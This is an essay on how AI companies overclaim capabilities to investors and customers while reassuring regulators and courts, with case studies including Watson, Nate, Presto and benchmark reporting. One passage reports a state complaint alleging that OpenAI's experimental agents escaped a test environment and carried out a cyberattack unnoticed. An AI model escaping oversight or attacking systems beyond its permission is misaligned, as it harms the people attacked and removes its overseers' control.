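# Corporate overclaiming and reassurance about AI, and their effect on how urgent AI safety seems

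## What overclaiming and reassurance are, and why one firm does both

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) often give different audiences conflicting descriptions of their systems. A firm may tell investors that its software will soon do the work of a whole department, and tell a regulator that it only helps the people who work there. Outsiders can seldom test these systems, so firms' statements have a good deal of influence on what the public believes about the power and danger of AI.

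AI safety covers the harms of products already on sale, such as wrong answers, misinformation and help with cyberattacks. It also covers more extreme risks, up to the loss of human control over AI. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the AI company Anthropic's warning to prospective shareholders that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

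Overclaiming means stating that a product can do more, or will do it sooner, than the speaker's evidence supports at the time. Reassurance is a statement meant to lower an audience's estimate of risk, by playing down what a system can do or by vouching for its safeguards. Reassurance may be true, and a firm with a modest product and sound safeguards should offer it. But a firm that vouches for a safeguard it has never tested is both overclaiming and reassuring. A safety warning is a public statement that an AI system, or AI in general, could cause serious harm. Perceived urgency is how soon and how strongly an audience thinks AI risk needs action, whatever the true risk is.

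The more common word is hype. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses a definition from the scholar Placani, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and includes journalists and influencers among the people who produce it. Overclaiming is narrower because it ties a statement to one speaker and to what that speaker knew at the time. Bowman (2021) described the opposite problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complaining that researchers on language software often played down their field's successes in reaction to hype.

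### One product and its audiences

In an invented example, a firm called Harrow sells Adjuster, a program that reads insurance claims and proposes what to pay. In Harrow's own tests, Adjuster's proposals matched those of experienced staff on 81% of simple claims, but it did badly on injury claims.

| Audience | What Harrow tells it | What the audience controls |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Within two years Adjuster will run an insurer's entire claims department. | Capital |
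| Customer (an insurer) | Adjuster settles claims as well as your best people. | Sales |
| Regulator | Adjuster makes suggestions, and a trained person decides every claim. | Licences and permits |
| Court (a claimant has sued) | Our contract told the insurer not to rely on Adjuster's output. | Liability |

The top two descriptions make the product seem more significant, and the bottom two make it seem less so. Harrow did not necessarily plan this. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) advises companies to put compliance, investor and publicity statements about AI through one shared review, which makes sense only if separate teams tend to write them.

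Investors pay for what a firm might become, which rewards large claims. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that investors who do not look closely may pay premium prices for capabilities that are still experimental or make little economic difference. But investors can also sue, so firms write more cautiously in formal documents. Anthropic's October 2026 share filing gave 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, by Ortutay's count. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that these included the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies go that far. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual filings by over 7,000 companies in the United States, and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. It also found that many of the passages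 were generic, which leaves investors little to act on.

Customers pay for work done, so sales pitches also play up what AI can do. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, cites OpenAI's comparison of its model to a helpful friend with "PhD-level intelligence" and the AI agents that Google and IBM advertise as able to act for a user with little or no oversight. The contract with the same customer may promise much less, because a lawyer wrote it to hold up in court. In its terms of use for the consumer version of its assistant Copilot, Microsoft (2025) told users that the product was "for entertainment purposes only" and that they should not rely on it for important advice. Those terms do not apply by default to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version.

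Regulators can stop a product from operating. California's motor vehicle department suspended the permit of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, after one of its cars struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. A firm dealing with regulators therefore does best to appear modest and in control. But governments also buy AI, and a buyer may resent the limits that would reassure a regulator. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026, Nolan reports, President Trump announced an order for every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products.

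Courts can hold a company liable, and both its boasts and its assurances can be used as evidence against it. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opened a case against OpenAI over a cyberattack that its experimental agents had carried out in July. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while its staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI's best answer to these allegations may be that anyone's ability to foresee the attack was limited.

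Staff and recruits are a fifth audience. They have rare skills, and they can leave and talk; Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher quit in September with a warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", while lawyers were already working on the company's share listing. This audience probably encourages both overclaiming and reassurance, because a recruit wants to hear that the work is momentous and that the employer is handling it responsibly. Employees can compare what they hear with what they see at work, which investors and regulators mostly cannot.

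### Why separate audiences make exaggeration easier

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker in this position, who knows a fact that two listeners do not. The speaker's statements are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can verify or enforce them. One example is a firm that wants a high rating from bond raters and low wage demands from its union. If it speaks to each privately, it will always tell the raters that it is prospering and the union that it is short of money, so neither has reason to believe it. If it speaks to both at once, a claim that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other, so the firm may become believable.

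The same arithmetic applies to investors and regulators. If a firm's system is powerful, let v₁ be what the firm gains when investors believe it is powerful rather than modest. If the system is modest, let v₂ be what the firm gains when they believe it is modest rather than powerful. Let w₁ and w₂ be the corresponding gains with regulators. Honest talk with investors alone can last only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and honest talk with regulators alone can last only if neither w₁ nor w₂ is negative. Honest talk in front of both audiences requires only that neither v₁ + w₁ nor v₂ + w₂ is negative.

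Suppose a firm with a powerful system gains 3 if investors believe the truth about it (v₁ = 3) but loses 1 if regulators do (w₁ = −1), while a firm with a modest system loses 1 if investors believe the truth (v₂ = −1) and gains 3 if regulators do (w₂ = 3). In private, the modest firm would exaggerate to investors and the powerful firm would play its system down to regulators. In public, where both audiences hear the same statement, either firm gains 2 overall by telling the truth. Public honesty is worthwhile here because a firm gains more from giving one audience a true impression than from giving the other a false one. If false impressions were worth as much as true ones, firms would be honest in public only if the two audiences mattered equally to them.

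A second audience can also make a firm's public statements less informative. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that would be honest with the capital market in private, but whose public statements also reach a rival that might enter its market. If the firm cares more about keeping the rival out than raising money, its public statements inform neither audience, an outcome Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested such games in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding an audience changes communication between speaker and listener.

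A firm with something to exaggerate therefore has a motive to keep its audiences separate, as Tesla's statements to drivers and to a state regulator illustrate. The model leaves out reputation and legal penalties, both of which affect AI firms. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers of frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time) to publish a safety framework and to give the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements in what developers send the state. Pao and colleagues expect investors' lawyers and regulators to compare such records with the sales pitch, which would undo the separation between audiences, though only after the fact.

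### When a statement counts as overclaiming

Critics often use "hype" to describe false claims about the present, failed forecasts and optimistic opinions, though each requires different evidence to assess.

Claims about the present are the easiest to check. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks those problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature (Fortune, 2025). Weil was overclaiming because his announcement went beyond the information he had. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, an earlier post about one such find had openly said that the problem was solved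 20 years before, and the mathematician Mark Sellke had written only that ten problems were "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", and later deleted his post. Bloom's correction refuted that claim but did not show what later models could or couldn't do in mathematics.

The date matters because a claim that is false when made can later become true. Apple advertised a set of AI features as "available now" while many were still in development, according to an inquiry by the NAD, an advertising watchdog, described in TechSpot's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims*. Most of the features arrived later in software updates. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) requires an advertiser to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. Later proof that the claim was true does not absolve the firm, although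 the Commission will often decline to prosecute. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim would do and on what experts in the field would expect, so "safe to use unsupervised" needs far more evidence than "writes faster emails".

Applied to AI generally, the rule separates whether a speaker had grounds for a claim from whether the claim came true, two questions that people often confuse. A firm that guesses wildly and turns out to be right has still overclaimed. Critics who call a claim hype may be right about the evidence and wrong about the outcome, particularly when the technology is improving fast. Critics are also biased if Bowman is right that researchers have slanted their accounts to offset the hype.

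A failed forecast is weak evidence of overclaiming. Harrow's promise that Adjuster will run a claims department within two years may fail because a supplier went bankrupt. The promise was overclaiming if Harrow's engineers had scheduled five years for the work, or if nobody had estimated the time at all. Repeating the promise after a missed deadline, with no new results to support it, would also be evidence of overclaiming. The firm usually holds the decisive evidence, so lawsuits and leaks reveal more about forecasts than a missed deadline does.

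Opinions are even harder to judge. The standard American treatment is *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a US Supreme Court case about the documents that companies file when they sell shares. Justice Elena Kagan contrasted "the coffee is hot", which expresses certainty, with "I think the coffee is hot", which does not. An opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker does not believe it, or if it contains a false fact, as when a chief executive says she thinks the company's televisions are the sharpest "because" of a patented technology that it does not have. It can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume, for example that nobody had looked into the question. But leaving out one known fact that points the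 other way is not enough to make an opinion misleading.

Some praise is too vague to test, and lawyers call it puffery. In a case against the lender Upstart, described in Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025), a federal court held that investors could not sue the firm for calling its AI model a "fairly magical thing" but could sue over its claim of a "significant advantage" over traditional credit scoring. A court in Michigan made a similar distinction about Cruise's wording in March 2025. Investors could not sue over "fully driverless", which they would have taken to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, but they could sue over "Level 4", a grade of autonomy that an engineering body has defined. The court did not decide whether the claims it allowed to proceed were false. Puffery is too vague to count as overclaiming, but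 it can still influence what the public expects of a machine.

### The cycle

In the overclaiming and reassurance cycle, a firm makes a large claim, the claim brings alarm or scrutiny, the firm reassures people, and it makes another claim once the pressure eases. Harrow's promise to run whole claims departments might frighten a legislator who believes it or draw scrutiny from a journalist who doubts it. Harrow tells the legislature that a trained person decides every claim, the hearing ends, and a year later the firm launches Adjuster 2 with a bolder promise.

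The four-step cycle differs from the better-known "hype cycle" of the consultancy Gartner, which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) summarises as inflated expectations, then disillusionment, then stabilisation. The four-step cycle tracks the speaker's behaviour rather than the audience's expectations. Unlike Gartner's, it doesn't require disappointment, since a product can cause alarm precisely because it works as advertised.

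Firms do not always overclaim first and reassure once they face scrutiny. When users found the "entertainment purposes" disclaimer in the Copilot terms and mocked it online, Microsoft responded by again presenting the product as more than entertainment. A spokesperson called the wording "legacy language" that no longer reflected how people use Copilot and promised to change it, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*. A firm may also make the claim and offer the reassurance on the same day, to different people.

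If the cycle of overclaiming and reassurance repeats often enough, it could change public trust (whether people believe AI firms and rely on their products) and policy attention (the time and effort lawmakers and agencies give to AI risk). It is hard to predict whether either would rise or fall. Inflated claims may make AI safety seem more urgent to people who believe them and less urgent to people who have seen earlier claims fail. Reassurance may calm lawmakers, or provoke them if it proves unfounded.

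The third outcome is the credibility of later safety warnings, which matters even if the first two recover. After a run of warnings that came to nothing, listeners may stop responding to new ones, which psychologists call the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect. Failed sales promises might do similar harm if listeners treat both promises and warnings as talk from the same industry. Whether they should depends on how much more likely a firm is to issue a warning when the danger is real than when it is not.

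## How claims about AI are inflated to sell it

An exaggerated claim about AI usually starts from something true. A program does one task well, and its seller describes it in words that lead buyers to expect much more. Some firms lie, and American regulators have caught a fair number of them, mostly small ones. The largest developers more often exaggerate by presenting a real result in a flattering way, or by making predictions that nobody can check yet.

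### Names and comparisons with people

In the early 1980s companies began to sell expert systems, programs that make decisions in a narrow field by following rules drawn from interviews with specialists. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) describes the exhibition hall at that year's convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The company selling a product named TIMM, The Intelligent Machine Model, said in its brochure "We've built a better brain" and added that expert systems "don't get sick, resign, or take early retirement". A competitor said in its own brochure that AI had "finally come of age". IBM, Xerox and Digital Equipment were more cautious.

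Some of these programs were useful. Prospector, a geology program, reportedly found copper and molybdenum deposits worth millions of dollars that specialists had missed. But its rules covered how to identify rock formations, not how rocks form. Caduceus, a medical program said to contain 80% of the knowledge in internal medicine, had no information about blood flowing through arteries and veins.

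A human doctor who can diagnose rare diseases also knows how blood circulates. A buyer who thinks of the diagnostic program Caduceus as an artificial doctor will assume that it has this knowledge too, and may trust it in cases its rules do not cover. The comparison misleads even if every statement about the program's test results is accurate.

The association was handing out bumper stickers that read "AI: It's for Real", but researchers at the convention saw that the claims about AI were inflated. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter complained that the exhibitors behaved as if "artificial intelligence had already been invented". Roger Schank of Yale, who had founded an AI company, told the closing session that the field was "nowhere near the solution". Some of their colleagues feared an "AI winter", in which disappointed backers would stop paying for research.

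Comparisons between AI and people remain common. In 2024, Anthropic said Claude 3 Opus had "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks", a phrase quoted in Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* Such comparisons have a much better basis now than in 1984, because current models handle a vast range of subjects, but they can still lead buyers to assume that a model's weaknesses will resemble a person's.

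### Claims made before the evidence

IBM once calmed customers by insisting that computers only did what people told them. Decades later, it promoted its Watson system as a revolution in medicine. Watson had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and about three years later IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. The medical news site STAT investigated the product in 2017, and its article also ran in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

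An IBM sales representative had said that Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. But its recommendations came from training by a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who taught it which treatments they preferred for which patients. The training did not use data on which patients survived, and Watson searched the medical literature only for articles to display beside each recommendation. Some buyers did not understand this. The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that Watson's database covered how clinicians around the world treated each cancer and what had worked best.

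IBM had run no clinical trials and had not let outside scientists review the product. Most of the public research measured how often Watson's advice matched that of a hospital's own doctors. At one Danish hospital the rate was about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy Watson. Elsewhere it reached 96% for some cancers. The 2026 systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found a similar range across 26 studies, from 23.2% to 95.83%, with less agreement on older patients and advanced disease. Agreement is a weak test because it doesn't show whether Watson or the doctors were wrong when they differed, and even a high rate shows only that the system can reproduce existing practice, which is much less than IBM was promising.

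IBM's own staff had found more serious problems. In June and July 2017 Andrew Norden, a deputy chief health officer at IBM's Watson Health division, presented slides containing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to Healthcare Dive. A doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM that the hospital bought the product "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases. *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the slides attributed much of the problem to training Watson on a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones, although IBM had insisted that the advice relied on real patient data. *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, in KFF Health News, noted that IBM was promoting Watson to hospitals around the world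 at the time. Norden left the company that August. In STAT's article the next month, he rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the product, and asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes.

These slides make Watson an unusually clear case of overclaiming, because they show what people inside IBM knew while it was still selling the product. STAT obtained them only in 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that IBM called STAT's report "not an accurate or timely representation" and pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year and 84,000 patients whose care the product had supported. STAT found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

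Some customers were also satisfied. A doctor at Manipal Hospitals in India said that Watson usually took seconds to reach the same recommendation that a board of 20 physicians took a week to produce. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's advice nearly every time, which may well have improved their patients' treatment. IBM could have supported a claim that Watson helped hospitals short of specialists, but it had no support for the claim about new approaches. MM+M reported that by 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or scaled back their cancer projects with Watson. One of them, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, had spent more than $60 million on a separate Watson project before shelving it.

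### Staged demonstrations

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". A person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand signs, while a voice comments immediately, as if the model were watching and listening. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson soon reported that no live conversation had taken place. Google's staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In one scene, Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from three gestures made one after another. Google's blog post for developers gave the actual prompt, which contained all three gestures at once and a hint that they belonged to a game.

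Google replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what using Gemini could be like. A note under the video disclosed that Google had shortened the delays and the answers. It did not mention the still frames or typed prompts, the facts viewers most needed to judge what the product could do. In 2025, more than a year after the video, Google released a version of Gemini that could discuss live camera images.

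Even when a demonstration is honest, the firm chooses which attempt to show, so viewers can't tell from one success how often the system fails.

### People passed off as software

AI washing means falsely telling investors or customers that a product uses AI, or exaggerating how much it does. In its crudest form, human workers secretly do the job. Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in about 2018 and told investors that it could "transact online without human intervention", except in unusual cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (April 2025) alleges that the share of purchases the app automated was "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the automation rate and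 told people that the rate was a trade secret.

Nate raised more than $40 million. It had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors allege that the technology never consistently completed purchases. Saniger, the company's former CEO, pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, had working speech recognition but overstated how much it did alone. In August 2023 the company said that the system "consistently takes over 95% of the orders without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* A few months later it disclosed that off-site workers, in places such as the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of customer interactions (The Star, *AI-powered drive-thru is actually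 run almost entirely by humans*, 2023). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) examined Presto's statements from November 2021 to May 2023 and found that it had falsely claimed to eliminate human order-taking. The SEC also found that for a time another company had owned and run the speech technology in every unit Presto had deployed.

Using people to check or correct AI is often sensible, and it becomes AI washing only when the seller hides or understates it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the difference. Press reports in 2024 alleged that about 1,000 workers in India checked almost three-quarters of transactions at Amazon's cashierless "Just Walk Out" shops. Amazon called the reports "erroneous" and said that the staff were reviewing the system (Hodge, 2026, *Criminally Overhyped*).

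### AI washing and the law

The SEC (2024) brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. The FTC followed in September 2024 with a set of cases it called Operation AI Comply. The table lists the main cases to date. The sums for DoNotPay and Click Profit come from State of AI and the sum for Cox Media from Record of Record, both unofficial sites.

| Firm and authority | Claim | What the authority found or alleged | Sum | Outcome |
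|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI learned from clients' data to predict successful investments | Found that it had no such AI | $225,000 penalty | Settled without admitting or denying the findings |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | Found the claim false | $175,000 penalty | Settled on the same terms |
| Joonko (SEC, 2024) | Customers praised its AI recruitment software | Alleged that the testimonials were fake | At least $21 million raised from investors | SEC charged the chief executive |
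| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | It sold the services of an "AI lawyer" | Alleged that it had not tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 | Settled |
| Presto (SEC, 2025) | Its AI removed the need for human order-taking | Found that most orders needed a person | No penalty, because Presto cooperated | Order to stop |
| Click Profit (FTC, 2025) | AI would help buyers earn money from online shops | Alleged that the promised earnings were false | More than $20 million | Judgment against the firm |
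| Nate (Justice Department and SEC, 2025) | Its app bought goods without human help | Alleged that it automated almost nothing | More than $40 million raised from investors | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| Cox Media and two others (FTC, 2026) | Their AI targeted advertisements by listening to people's conversations | Alleged that it did no such thing | $930,000 | Settled |

The authorities have concentrated on claims about the present, which they can compare with a firm's internal records. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of how common exaggeration is, and a worse one for exaggerated forecasts. Penalties in the settled SEC cases were small compared with the sums a company can raise with a good story. Criminal charges are a stronger deterrent to founders, since each of the two counts against Saniger carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

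Enforcement has continued under President Trump, though with some retreat. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review past orders and change any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, Shadow AI Watch reported. But DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the Cox Media case as the FTC's thirteenth on AI washing since 2024, and notes seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses. The SEC has also made AI washing a priority, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

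Private lawsuits address subtler exaggerations. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, cites a count of 51 AI-related class actions by investors in five years, most of them alleging that a company had overstated its AI. Weiner, who heads a law firm's securities litigation practice, says many disputes now concern whether real AI affects a company's profits. Shares in Innodata, a data engineering firm, fell 30% after a short seller (an investor who profits when a share falls) accused it of exaggerating AI's role in its business.

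Matthew Podolsky, the acting US attorney who announced the charges against Saniger, argued that such deception also "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". That is plausible, but the charges and settlements contain no evidence of how investors reacted.

### Selected benchmark results

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions that developers use to compare AI models. Chan, a researcher who evaluates such models, wrote in 2024 that the scores in press releases are almost always correct, but that firms mislead through their choice of what to compare.

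One way to make a model look better is to compare it with an old version of a rival's model. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's GPT-4 using GPT-4's scores from March 2023, a year earlier. Claude scored lower than the newer GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find scores for both. Chan did not think Anthropic had acted unreasonably, and from personal use judged Claude 3 slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time, so Anthropic's conclusion was roughly correct even though its evidence was misleading.

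Companies can also test their own model under better conditions than its rivals. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. It had let GPT-4o reason step by step before answering, but the scores it gave for other models came from tests without such reasoning. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI mentioned the step-by-step reasoning in a caption but did not make clear that the other models hadn't used it. Its announcement also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four.

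An overall score can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Google's PaLM beat OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on the MMLU benchmark by 69.6% to 65%, but the OpenAI model was much better at coding and mathematics. Chan wrote that by 2024 PaLM was generally considered the worse of the two for most purposes.

Selective analysis can also make a model look less capable, which helps a company when the capability is dangerous. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. By Chan's account, the combined improvement across the stages was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated each stage as a separate experiment, which made the threshold for significance five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. Statisticians tighten the threshold when they test several unrelated hypotheses, but Chan objects that these stages were parts of a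 single task.

The best contrary evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which checked whether developers inflate the scores themselves. It tested eight leading models, one per developer, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared its results with the reported scores. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5. Epoch measured 84.5%, with a standard error (a measure of the random variation in its result) of 2.2 points, so the gap was about 0.55 standard errors. A gap would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the largest of the eight gaps was exactly one standard error.

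This is good evidence against large-scale cheating on that test. It does not rule out small exaggerations, because with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, Epoch could detect only gaps of at least roughly 4 to 6 points. Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, though chance alone would produce at least six out of eight about 14% of the time. Firms often advertise differences too small for Epoch to have detected, such as Claude 3 Opus's 0.4-point lead over GPT-4 on MMLU. Epoch also checked only one benchmark, which nearly every developer reports, so its result does not contradict Chan's complaint about which tests firms leave out.

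### Dated forecasts

Chief executives also sell AI by predicting when it will arrive. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his dates for self-driving Teslas, but several recent forecasts about AI have been more accurate.

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The first prediction came true in software, where programmers adopted agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex during 2025. The second is harder to judge because Altman did not say how large a change would count as material.

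In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Six months later, AI was not writing 90% of code across the software industry. In October Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, which was a narrower claim than the original. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Amodei's forecast was right about the direction but too early for the industry as a whole, and dismissing it as hype would have been less accurate than believing it.

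At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, from start to finish, which gives the forecast until January 2027. By early December 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Firms still employed engineers to decide what to build and review the results, so the forecast was defensible at the leading laboratories only for "most" of the work. The share of code that AI writes also overstates its share of the job, as Amodei had acknowledged in 2025 when he said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do.

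Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious on the same stage. He gave a 50% chance that a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He expected coding and mathematics to be easier to automate than natural science, because a computer can check the answers, while a scientific idea may need a slow experiment. The speed of progress in coding fits his reasoning. His 50% estimate is much harder to test because it is compatible with either outcome, and only a long series of such estimates could show whether he is a good forecaster.

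All three men profit if investors believe them, which is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts. But they also see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders do not, so they may have had better grounds than their critics. None has published enough of his evidence for outsiders to tell whether a particular forecast was inflated.

### Promises with no date

Other promises about AI are so large and vague that they are nearly impossible to check in the present. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* uses the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation that extend into an undefined future. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can perform any intellectual task that a person can. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype can keep attracting money and attention because it has no product or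 deadline to be judged against.

The paper attributes this durability to several kinds of uncertainty. Developers disagree about what AGI is, so a firm can announce it or postpone it by changing the definition. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly set a benchmark of at least $100 billion in profits, which could be met without any agreed technical achievement. The uses of AGI are also uncertain. Hassabis has said that it could cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy, after which people would travel to the stars. The same uncertainty means AGI can be presented as a threat to humanity, and that danger can also help sell it.

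The timing is also uncertain. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and five thousand is 2038. A month later Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The paper argues that such shifting timelines often reflect funding rounds and competition, but it is a theoretical work based on selected statements and does not test whether forecasts change with funding.

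Some of the forecasts it cites don't fit the description either. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave both a date and a probability when he estimated in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He published this estimate long before the present investment boom.

An honest expert who does not know when AGI will arrive will also give a wide range of dates, so vagueness alone cannot distinguish deep hype from sincere uncertainty. A more useful sign is whether the speaker also makes nearer-term predictions that could prove wrong. Amodei did this with his forecasts about code, which people could check within months. Investors and lawmakers cannot check a prediction of "a few thousand days" until the 2030s.

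## How firms calm customers and regulators

In the 1950s, the public's inflated idea of computers became a problem for the companies that sold them. The consultant Edmund Berkeley titled his 1949 book *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, and the press took up the comparison. Time asked in 1950 whether man could build a superman, and Collier's later asked, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" Fortune expected "office robots" to "eliminate the human element," according to *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, a chapter in a history of early business computing.

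### IBM and the giant brain

The historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases on this theme in IBM's archives. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports his explanation of the fear. Before buying a computer, a company usually had engineers look for tasks to automate. Employees who had to explain their jobs to the engineers suspected that the machine would replace them, and they did not believe managers who promised that nobody would be fired.

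*The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* argues that most of the resistance to computers came from managers, because the machines often changed their work most directly. Yood adds that senior executives were reluctant to hand over data to young computer specialists. IBM had to sell to these people, so it had a commercial reason to make computers seem less clever.

From the early 1950s IBM worked to reassure the public that computers would not take over. One product of this effort was *Desk Set*, a 1957 romantic comedy in which Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who brings a computer into a television network's reference library. Katharine Hepburn plays the head librarian, who suspects that he has come to abolish her job. In one scene a computer dismisses the whole research staff, the head of the network and the efficiency expert, who is not on the payroll. The library's machine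 malfunctions when a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and it is fixed with a hairpin. IBM supplied the equipment, the operators and the training, and the closing credits thanked it prominently. The chapter sums up the film's message as computers being "useful but dimwitted servants, and unlikely masters".

The computer industry also ran a wider publicity campaign to dispel the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs. By Yood's account, the campaign included testimony to Congress. The industry was nearly right about layoffs. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied 20 companies where the installation of a large computer had affected 2,800 employees, and found that the companies had laid off only nine. But Yood points out that some companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. A count of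 layoffs therefore does not show how many fewer clerks these companies went on to employ.

The industry's promise to executives that computers would transform the business proved less accurate than its assurance to clerks that computers were dim. By the late 1950s, Penn State reports, computers had failed to deliver the rapid gains in office productivity that salesmen had promised, and had automated little beyond simple tasks such as payroll. In a 1968 survey, only half of the companies using computers were convinced that the investment had paid off. Fortune reported the next year that most businesses were finding that manufacturers, consultants and their own computer staff had "oversold" them.

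### Machines that only do what they are told

The usual reassurance was that computers only do what people tell them. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported a careful version of this argument from Arthur Samuel, a consultant to IBM's director of research. In the late 1950s Samuel had taught a computer to play checkers. A game offers about 10⁴⁰ choices, too many to search, so he had the computer look some moves ahead and gave it two learning routines. One recorded past positions and how they had turned out, and the other improved how the computer judged positions. The computer was soon beating him consistently.

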